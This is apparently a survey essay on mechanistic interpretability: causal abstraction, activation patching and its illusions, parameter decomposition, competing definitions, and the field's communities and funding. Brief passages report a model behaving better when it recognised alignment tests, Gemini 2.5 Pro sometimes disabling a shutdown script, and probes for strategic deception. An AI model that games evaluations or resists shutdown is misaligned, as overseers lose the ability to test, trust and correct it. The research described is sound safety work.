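In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argued that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. In their view, most research on explaining AI produced separate tools for separate situations. A tool might show which parts of a picture mattered for a classification, but nobody could combine such results into an account of how the whole system worked.

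For example, CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as important would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new cases.

Kästner and Crook recommend three activities from biology. Decomposition divides a behaviour into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned. Kästner and Crook found all three in the Distill team's work on curves. They regard building curve neurons by hand as a severe test, one that the team's explanation would probably have failed if it were false. The test showed that the proposed algorithm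 could produce the observed responses, but a different algorithm might produce them too.

The Distill team adopted this approach years before the philosophers described it, so the paper is stronger evidence that the comparison with biology fits the research than that philosophy guided the research. The paper also relies mainly on one case, from a network whose weights people can view as images.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping states

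Causal abstraction connects an algorithm with a network's activations by experiment. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explained it with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers, stores the result somewhere, and then adds the third. To test it:

1. Write the hypothesis as an algorithm with a variable for the stored sum, S = x + y, and the output S + z.
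2. Choose a place in the network that might hold S.
3. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and save the state at that place.
4. Run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the state there with the saved one.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

In the algorithm, the swap replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12. The network should give 12 as well. Other results would suggest that the state holds something else:

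| What the swapped state holds | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| Only the first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 15 |

A single output of 12 could be a coincidence. Three digits from 0 to 9 make 1,000 inputs, and so a million ordered pairs to swap between. If the network and the algorithm give the same output for every pair, and still do when the researcher instead swaps the state that holds the third number, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues call the swap an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as activation patching, but here the researcher first predicts the exact output.

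The algorithm can be much simpler than the network. Every neuron in one layer may connect to every neuron in the next, while the algorithm has only two additions.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not", and a known tree-shaped algorithm gave the right answers. A BERT-based network got 88 percent right and its internal states partly matched the algorithm's, while an LSTM got 46 percent right and showed no such match.

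### Scoring a partial match

A partial match needs a score. The usual one is interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm agree}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example in which a network answers correctly for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The proposed algorithm has two internal variables, and each is tested with 16 swaps, one for every ordered pair of combinations. The network and the algorithm agree on 26 of the 32 swaps, a score of 81.25 percent, so correct answers to every combination do not show that the network uses the algorithm. The researchers then trained the network on the swaps, which raised the score to 100 percent without changing any of its ordinary answers.

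Early versions of the method looked for each variable in a set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for each variable in a set of directions, called a subspace. The search trains a rotation of a layer's axes so that swapping the values along some of the new axes changes the output as the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to the language model Alpaca. It says researchers are "licensed" to call an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network when the algorithm's causal structure matches the network's under a particular alignment, which is a choice of which part of the network stands for which variable. Researchers can therefore make this claim only for the alignment they tested.

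### Can a patch create an illusion?

A trained search for the right direction might find one that changed the output as desired but that the network did not normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

A network with three hidden neurons shows how it can happen. The first neuron copies the input, but nothing later reads it. The second is always zero, although the output would add twice its value if it ever became active. The third also copies the input, and the output adds its value once:

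$$\text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives the state (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. The network passes its input to the output through the third neuron.

Patching the run on 1 with the value from the run on 5, but only along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), changes the state to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. By this test, the direction appears to carry the input to the output, even though it excludes the only neuron that does. The patch works because the direction combines a neuron that holds the information but doesn't affect the output with one that can affect the output but is normally inactive.

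Makelov and colleagues recommend patching only the part of the direction that later layers can read, as a check. In this example, that part is the second neuron, and patching it has no effect because it is zero in both runs. They expect such directions to be common, because any MLP layer between two parts of a circuit should contain one if those parts communicate through the residual stream.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the word "illusion", arguing that the definition would also reject explanations that researchers have good reason to want. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that their toy example looks different along other axes. Replacing the first two neurons in the network above with the directions (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0) gives two directions that both carry the input and affect the output. When the input rises from 1 to 5, the first direction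 raises the output by 4, the second lowers it by 4, and the third neuron raises it by 4. One could say that the network has a real pathway along the first direction and another along the second that always cancels it.

The arithmetic is the same under both descriptions, so the disagreement is partly about which units are real. If neurons are the natural units, the patch has activated a dormant neuron, whereas if all directions have equal standing, it has disrupted a balance between the patched direction and a pathway that cancels it. Neither description supports calling the patched direction the mechanism, because even the second has to include the cancelling pathway.

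### When a part does more than the whole

The same toy network explains a puzzle in published results, where patching a single direction sometimes has a larger effect than replacing the whole state. Patching along (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) raises the output from 1 to 9, while replacing the whole state raises it only to 5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) investigated cases like this in language models. In CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Other researchers had trained a direction for sentiment that scored 109.8 percent, where the whole state scored 100.

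Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that when a state is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. In the toy network they add up exactly. The direction (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) has an effect of 8 and the whole state has an effect of 4, so the remaining directions must contribute −4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect of the opposite sign, and the larger effect does not necessarily mean that the part represents the concept more cleanly.

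Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the usual objective for training the search, which keeps rewarding a direction for making the desired answer more likely even after its effect exceeds that of the whole state. They trained a direction this way on film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, using the last state before the output. The direction moved the answer three times as far as switching the entire review did. They then changed only the objective, to match the effect of switching the whole input. Across 14 models, this brought the learned effect close to that target.

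Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the problem because it usually records only which answer scored highest. If patching the whole state already produces the desired answer, a patch with three times the effect gets the same score. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found directions that had an effect where patching the whole state had no significant effect, mostly because these directions changed the attention patterns in later layers. A paper that claims to locate a mechanism should therefore also report the result of patching the whole state.

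### Any algorithm can fit

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, which are linear. The definition of causal abstraction has no such limit, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed what happens without it. They proved that any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
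- Every layer gives different inputs different states.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

In the proof, the map between network and algorithm works much like a lookup table. Each input has its own state, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input and assign the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map can select a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the researcher then credits the network with computation that the map performed.

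Such a map might exist but be impossible to learn from a limited set of examples, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. Their non-linear maps were reversible networks, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it. One test used the indirect-object task in Pythia models, with an algorithm that records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With an eight-layer map, the score was nearly perfect for a 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, and even before training, when its weights were random. The model itself only started to learn the task around step 3,000. In another test, which involved comparing pairs of inputs, the score for a small untrained network was over 80 percent.

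The scores were for swaps held out from training, so the maps had not just memorized examples. But not every algorithm fitted in practice. On the comparison task, one that simply copied the first input stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps.

A high score is therefore evidence of a mechanism only if researchers restrict the map. Requiring a linear map removes the problem but assumes that the network stores the algorithm's variables in directions. The small GRUs that stored tokens at different sizes in the same directions would violate that assumption. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be, and compare this to an older, unresolved debate about how powerful a probe should be.

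In their results, linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained language model, and simpler non-linear maps succeeded as training went on. This suggests, as a partial answer, that we may learn more about the network from how simple a map can be than from whether some map fits. Even then, several algorithms may fit equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found with small networks.

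### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for mechanisms in a model's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that they should look there because training encodes mechanisms in the weights. Earlier researchers had split weight matrices with standard mathematical methods, including singular value decomposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first version of parameter decomposition, argues that singular value decomposition cannot separate mechanisms in superposition and works on only one layer at a time.

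Current versions write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and u is (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) give a reading of 5, and the subcomponent writes (5, 0). The activations (0.8, −0.6) give a reading of 0, so it writes nothing, and the network does not need this piece of its weights on that input. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

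Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, started without a firm view of what a mechanism is. They instead listed four properties that would make a set of components good candidates:

1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. Each input needs as few of them as possible.
3. Removing any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

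The third property is the strictest. Suppose one component raises a word's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Both would be unnecessary under a weaker test, since removing them together changes nothing, but both matter under the third property because removing only one changes the score. This property also excludes a decomposition with a separate component for every input. Such components could reproduce each answer when used alone, but they would interfere with one another when several were present.

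A network has too many combinations of subcomponents to test them all, so the second version of the method, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tested random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary, which searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents whose removal does the most damage. A separate network, trained at the same time, predicts which subcomponents each input needs.

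Researchers decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and processing a token required 205 of them on average. When the researchers varied the method's capacity from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed, whereas larger transcoders kept producing more latents. One would expect this result if the method finds units that belong to the network, though a consistent bias in the training objective could also produce it.

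The decomposition also gave reason to doubt that an attention head should be treated as a unit. One head in the second layer attended mostly to the previous token, and earlier researchers would have called it a previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one pair of subcomponents produced this behaviour in several heads. When they removed the pair's contribution, all of those heads stopped attending to recent tokens.

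As a further test, they edited the model by hand. They changed the output of a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, ":o". The edit worked, but conventional training on 947 examples had the same effect with less disturbance to other text. The researchers also say they picked an unusually easy case.

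The method does not yet meet its own third requirement. When the adversary took 20 steps to choose what to remove, the model's predictions changed moderately, with a divergence of 0.83 from the original. With 160 steps, the divergence was 25 and the model no longer worked. Bushnaq and colleagues have no rule for how much resistance is enough. They do not want perfect resistance, because an adversary can add up tiny, irrelevant effects until they matter. Keeping only the subcomponents the method marked as needed also made the model worse at predicting text, about as good as the original had been after roughly a tenth of its training.

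They also call their account incomplete because their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but a graph alone isn't enough to calculate the output. In Marr's terms, they have found candidates for the working parts but have not yet stated the whole algorithm. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposes only what a model uses on a chosen set of data, which takes less computation and may help with larger models.

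### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

The definitions of these two years differ mainly in which of Marr's levels they describe and how easily evidence could count against them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. Under this definition, a set of weights with a precise causal role is not yet an explanation. In contrast, Bushnaq and colleagues' four properties do not require anyone to understand the components.

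Sun and Toneva consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test compares models without specifying the algorithm. To check it, they wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted. The test rated networks with the same algorithm as highly similar. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test can therefore detect a shared mechanism at more than one level of detail, at least where researchers already know the right answer.

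Joshi and colleagues object that papers use "mechanism" for different causal quantities, and they want researchers to name the quantity instead. For example, under their proposal a researcher could report that changing certain activations changes refusal on the tested prompts, but could not call those activations "the refusal mechanism".

The most recent definition is also the broadest. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations, of the units they represent, or of the transformations applied to them, that "together produce a particular model behaviour". Under this definition, a circuit is one way to describe a mechanism. The definition is close to the philosophers' definition of 2000 and covers nearly everything the field studies.

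| Source | What it asks for | What would count against a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | An algorithm that responds to swaps as the network does | A swap with different outputs |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Simple pieces of the weights, few of them needed at once | Damage from removing pieces marked as unnecessary |
| Sun and Toneva | The same set of possible implementations | Activations that reliably tell two models' implementations apart |
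| Barez and colleagues | Organised parts that together produce a behaviour | Left to separate tests |

The last definition is usefully loose, since a survey needs a word that covers rival theories. Barez and colleagues put stricter demands into a separate framework for evaluating claims. They also warn that a mechanism confirmed by experiment may be only one of several behind a behaviour, and that finding it does not guarantee control over that behaviour. In April 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* still reported that the field had no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

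### Whether stricter definitions changed practice

Parameter decomposition is the clearest case of a definition changing what researchers built. Bushnaq and colleagues turned each of their four properties into a constraint or a term in the training loss, and they added the adversary because they had made the third property stricter. Causal abstraction had a wider effect, since several benchmarks now rank methods by how well they produce the output an algorithm predicts.

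Researchers have been slower to limit their conclusions. Joshi and colleagues found that papers on circuits often present a circuit as the key cause of a behaviour when the evidence shows only that removing it changes the output on the tested prompts. The benchmarks that Tanyel and Ayvaz examined already reported whole-state patching as a baseline, so readers could see that a learned direction scored higher than the whole state that contained it. Some researchers noticed this, but others took the higher score as a sign of a better method.

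The test with non-linear maps could also have come sooner. Distributed alignment search appeared in March 2023, and reversible networks had existed since 2017, but Sutter and colleagues did not publish their results until July 2025. Researchers had already tried linear maps on random networks and sometimes found scores above chance. Sutter and colleagues say that most work on causal abstraction used linear maps because of the linear representation hypothesis, so the idea that features are directions had influenced the test for mechanisms. But linear maps also take less compute to train and are easier to interpret, so they would have been the obvious first choice under any definition of a feature.

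## "Mechanistic" as the name of a community, and other causes of the agenda

Many researchers call their field "mechanistic interpretability", although they disagree about what a mechanism is. Chris Olah coined the phrase, which first appeared in the Circuits thread, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. The thread's opening essay in 2020 set out to study the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Olah later explained that he wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps.

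In 2020 that was the obvious contrast. Machine learning still mostly meant image classification. At that year's ICML, one of the field's main conferences, over three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. For image classifiers, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which are often made by calculating how fast the network's score changes with each pixel. A map may highlight a dog's snout, but it does not show what the network computes from it. Researchers had also begun to distrust the maps. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps looked much the same after they randomised the network's weights.

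At first, the word "mechanistic" ruled out a particular method, but a few years later researchers who used the name were calculating slopes again. They now calculated them for connections inside the network instead of for pixels, as in edge attribution patching.

### Four senses of one word

By 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe could distinguish four uses of the term:

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
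|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that explains a network through causal mechanisms among its internal states |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models |

A linguist who patches activations to find out how a model matches verbs to plural subjects, and publishes the result at a language conference, is doing mechanistic work in both technical senses but not in the narrow cultural one. An AI safety researcher might instead train a linear probe for lying, without changing anything inside the model, and post the result on a forum. That work is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense but not in the narrow technical one.

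Some researchers want an even stricter technical sense, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. An explanation based on induction heads alone would not meet it. A full explanation of why a model continues "ABABA" with "B" would also have to show how the model detects the repeating pattern and how attending to an earlier "B" leads it to predict another.

Saphra and Wiegreffe think the shift from the narrow to the broad technical sense may have been inevitable, because nobody can reverse engineer a network without looking inside it. They find the cultural senses harder to explain by logic alone. Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, avoided a strict definition in a popular 2022 guide and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but did not count the paper he credited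 with inventing it. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, said in 2024 that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability work seemed to lie mainly in the authors' social network.

### Probes under the new name

The field's workshop descriptions show the change. The first ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, in 2024, defined the subject as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms". ICML's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026) described methods to "analyze and understand a model's internals", meaning its weights and activations. Nanda helped organise both, so a change of organisers does not fully explain the new wording.

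The broader description covers linear probes. In 2026, someone asked on a forum whether people really used "mechanistic interpretability" for probes that had nothing to do with mechanisms. Someone replied that they did, and linked to the posters at that year's ICML workshop. A year earlier, an ICML workshop on "actionable interpretability" had included similar work, such as a poster on probes for deception.

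Researchers in other fields have picked up the broad sense too. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a robotics paper, describes probing as a class of mechanistic interpretability techniques. The paper fits a linear function to the activations of a robot's control model to monitor the robot as it works. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka noted in 2025 that people often classed probing as mechanistic, although probing is older than the name.

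Barez and colleagues still define "mechanistic" by causation, so a probe meets their criteria only when someone uses its direction to change what the model does. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues set a probe's threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary conversations. It then caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses in their tests, but they still judged it too weak to be a robust defence. A probe can be a useful alarm without explaining how the model deceives, but a reader who takes "mechanistic" in the narrow sense might expect that explanation too.

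### "Pragmatic" and "ambitious"

In early December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up trying to reverse engineer whole networks and now chose problems by how much solving them might help make advanced AI safe. It advised researchers to pick a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal, and to try the simplest methods first.

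Its main example came from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The team did not have to explain how the model recognised a test. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than the simpler vector.

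In another example, DeepMind's researchers studied Gemini 2.5 Pro without examining its internals. They gave the model a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied. This experiment is not mechanistic in either technical sense and belongs to the field only because of who did it.

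The team agreed. It answered the question of whether this was really mechanistic interpretability with "no, it is not", and added, "Semantics are unimportant here." Some people have still cited the post as an example of what the term now means.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared full understanding to using a debugger, which shows a programmer what a program is doing, whereas printing a few values at a time gives only hints. He also argued that methods people understand are more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to show warning signs before they fail.

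People now call this goal "ambitious mechanistic interpretability". They added the adjective because "mechanistic interpretability" had come to include other kinds of work. *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*, a report on a 2026 workshop, classes probing and steering as "standard interpretability" and contrasts them with the ambitious kind.

It is less clear how far the two programmes differ. One reply to Gao argued that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that if "full understanding" only means that people can give more reliable answers than before, there is little reason to call it ambitious instead of pragmatic. But the two groups do choose different models to study. Gao's group trains new models with sparse weights, and he hopes to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series. DeepMind's team is wary of very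 small models because their quirks may not carry over to large ones.

Neither label seems to have caused the research it describes. DeepMind had already deprioritized sparse autoencoders in March 2025, and OpenAI had published its work on sparse weights in November. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda presented the new approach as a change his team had already made. The labels may still influence what newcomers choose to work on. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of the 2026 ICML *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* around the debate, and the previous workshop had attracted more than 600 people.

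### Two communities, one kind of model

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been looking inside neural networks for years before they encountered Olah's phrase. From about 2016 they published close studies of linguistic structure in networks, and in 2018 they started a workshop called BlackboxNLP. In 2020 ACL, their main conference, created a section for interpretability.

The mechanistic community came to language models from outside language research. The Circuits group switched from images to text in 2021, and many newcomers joined because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023, most of them shared results on forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against formal publication because better understanding of models might help people build more dangerous ones. Many language researchers did not know that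 this community existed.

When the mechanistic researchers began publishing at conferences, language researchers complained that they were repeating old work. Three cases bear this out.

In 2017, Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors so that each entry of the new code would be easier to interpret. They used penalties to keep most entries inactive, and a version of ReLU that capped values at 1. The autoencoders of 2023 applied much the same idea to activations inside a language model. Researchers could then run a test that wasn't possible with word vectors alone, raising a latent's activation to see what the model wrote next.

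In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang used a control to test how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They gave each word a random label, so that "cat" might always be 7, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. A language model wouldn't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 92 percent on random labels, much of the first score may come from memorising too. Similar doubts returned when researchers found high interpretability scores for autoencoders trained on random networks, and when flexible maps matched algorithms to untrained networks.

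Language researchers had also gone beyond controls to test whether a model uses what a probe finds. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed from a model's activations the information that a linear probe relied on, and checked whether the model's predictions got worse. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model used the property the probe detected. Three years later, Arditi's team ran a similar test by removing the refusal direction.

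The third case is activation patching. Jesse Vig and colleagues used it in 2020 to measure how much of GPT-2's gender bias passed through particular neurons and attention heads. They called their approach causal mediation analysis, because it treats a component as a mediator between the input and the output. Atticus Geiger independently developed the same operation and published it soon afterwards. In 2022, researchers outside that tradition called it "causal tracing" and "activation patching". Nanda's guide attributed it to one of the 2022 papers.

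Different vocabularies probably made these repetitions more likely, since a search for "activation patching" would not have found a paper on "causal mediation". But Geiger's case shows that people can reinvent a method within a single year, before different names could have made the earlier work hard to find. Forum publication is another explanation, since groups that do not read each other's work will repeat it even if they use the same terms.

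In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist posted the "logit lens", which takes the state after any layer of a transformer and converts it into scores for the next token, as if the model had stopped there. Researchers quickly applied it to many kinds of transformer. It was so easy to use that neither its name nor where it was published held it back. Like earlier probes, it later drew criticism for giving an incomplete causal account.

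### What each side tested alone

The two communities differed most clearly in their work on how attention heads work together. Language researchers had described many individual heads, including some that track grammatical relations. The mechanistic community explained how a pair of heads continues a repeated pattern, and then traced how groups of 20 or more perform a task. The word "circuit" suited this work because it means a set of connected parts. The mechanistic community was also particularly interested in why neurons have several meanings.

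Language researchers made more use of linguistics and of automata theory, the mathematics of simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1990s had already extracted such machines from recurrent networks, and they see recent work on circuits as similar. A state machine is another way to describe what a network computes, without having to say what a neuron or a direction means.

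Vocabulary may have contributed to these differences, but the researchers' training is at least as likely a cause. A linguist already has theories of grammar to test. Olah's group had spent years tracing connections in image networks, and it kept tracing connections when it moved to language models.

The spread of the label offers a better test, because it changed the name of some research without changing who did it. After 2023 many language researchers began to call their work mechanistic. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of "actionable mechanistic interpretability", appeared in an ACL publication. If the label had a strong effect on research, the two groups' experiments should have grown more alike once they shared it. Saphra and Wiegreffe saw some convergence by 2024, but the groups still differed in their interests and preferred conferences.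 They also thought that language researchers used the term partly to signal that they were following the mechanistic discussion. This suggests that the label affected which researchers talked to each other before it affected their experiments.

### Autoencoders against causal methods

In 2026 the sharpest methodological argument was between advocates of sparse autoencoders and advocates of causal methods such as distributed alignment search. This dispute does not follow the old boundary between the communities. Lee Sharkey, an early developer of autoencoders for language models, and Atticus Geiger, who developed causal abstraction, coauthored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

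The argument is partly about steering, which means making a model write about a chosen concept. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench, which compares steering methods. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and no method that changed the model's internals beat a plain prompt on the basic task. A later reply argued that autoencoders can beat simple baselines, so the ranking is still in dispute.

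The evidence is clearer when researchers already know which variable they are looking for. In a benchmark presented at ICML in 2025, distributed alignment search was the best method for locating such variables, and autoencoder latents did no better than ordinary neurons. The comparison is useful but uneven, because distributed alignment search trains on examples of the variable, while an autoencoder is trained without them.

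Each side also has good objections to the other. An autoencoder's loss does not single out one correct dictionary, and training a large dictionary takes a lot of compute. Causal methods usually need matched pairs of examples and a hypothesis to test, and a powerful enough search can find structure even in a random network. The two approaches also overlap. Researchers can intervene on an autoencoder's latents or use a probe's weights as a steering vector, so how a particular experiment used a method matters more than which family the method belongs to.

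DeepMind's team takes a position between the two. It still values autoencoders for open-ended discovery, but it advises researchers to build a dataset for the purpose when they know what they want to study.

### Tools and scores

Much of the popularity of autoencoders in 2024 came from the release of trained ones that people could download. Training the Gemma Scope collection took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of activations in the process. Few universities could have repeated this work, but any student could use the result. Other groups also released autoencoders and software. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, a participant in its summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

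These releases also reached the community of language researchers. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for 2025, including one that introduced a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, though a single paper can't show how common such work was.

Vocabulary influences research partly through released tools. People built large dictionaries because they thought of features as directions that a dictionary could recover. Once the dictionaries were public, though, people had a reason to study latents whatever they believed about features. A student with free latents and no budget for training anything else will probably study the latents.

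Scores had a similar effect. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders could rebuild activations with a given number of active latents. The team later concluded that this work had slowed its progress, because nobody knew how a lower error related to an autoencoder's usefulness. It learned more from practical tests, such as comparing probes built on latents with ordinary probes.

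The score depended on the same idea of a feature as the dictionaries did, so that idea influenced the agenda through the score. But researchers also like having a number to improve, and they could have pursued this one without caring what a feature was.

Gao describes the opposite problem for circuits. The strictest tests of whether an explanation is complete give every existing method a score of zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. A more rigorous circuit may also look no more impressive than an earlier one, so people have little reason to publish it. He thinks the field should reward rigour more. BlackboxNLP (2026) has taken a step in this direction with a special track for testing whether interpretability results are reproducible and reliable.

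### Money and training

Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. They also say that the MATS training program has been a key way into the field for people from outside machine learning since 2021. The podcast host Robert Wiblin estimates that the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

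The field may have grown because of this funding rather than its vocabulary. Donors worried about dangerous AI could have paid for research on networks' internals under any name. Nanda's team still had that worry when it changed its methods, and one of its stated reasons for the change was that very powerful AI might arrive soon, which made slow research less attractive.

Funders can also influence a field by adopting its name. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a research funder. Applicants can learn from a list of open problems which questions belong to the field, so the label can affect who applies and how they describe their projects. Showing whether it also changes the experiments would require comparing successful and unsuccessful applications.

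Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on a vision model. *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a page on the funding website Manifund, later used the term to seek support for research on vision models, describing a gap that arose because most interpretability research was moving to language.

Growth in the number of papers does not single out either the money or the label. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, while Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted interpretability and analysis papers at the two main language conferences:

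| What the researchers counted | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science | – | 3 | 9 | 23 |
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" in Web of Science | – | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |
| Interpretability papers at ACL and EMNLP | 90 | – | 160 | – |

The mechanistic count grew almost eightfold in two years, but it started very small. It also leaves out forum posts and any paper that does not use the phrase, so it partly measures how quickly authors adopted the name. The count for language conferences rose by 78 percent in three years, largely before researchers there adopted the label. Interest in language models probably drove growth in both communities.

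### The influence of one laboratory

Anthropic's papers set much of the mechanistic community's agenda. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups to the company's 2023 work on sparse autoencoders, all from 2024. They list only seven works, spread over six years, as examples of language researchers' older interest in sparse codes. Neither list is a full count.

The idea of a sparse code was available to both groups, so it alone cannot explain the difference. Cunningham and colleagues published similar results at about the same time as Anthropic, in many of the same terms. Anthropic had more computing power, a well-known team and, by May 2024, a version of Claude that described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A commenter on DeepMind's post, who had long been sceptical of the approach, blamed its dominance on deference to Olah.

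Mosbach and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about inferring this kind of influence from citations. In their survey of 138 people in language research, 60 percent of those who did not work on interpretability said that it gave them research ideas. But when the team examined highly influential papers from outside interpretability, it found that they cited interpretability findings without being driven by them. The follow-ups to Anthropic's work are better evidence of influence than a citation count, because most of them used or tried to improve the same tool.

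The laboratory's influence is hard to separate from that of its vocabulary, because the same papers introduced the terms, the methods and the demonstrations. DeepMind's history offers a partial test. After its team switched from "features" to "latents" in 2024, it kept training autoencoders and trying to lower their error. It cut back on that work only after the disappointing comparison with simple probes.
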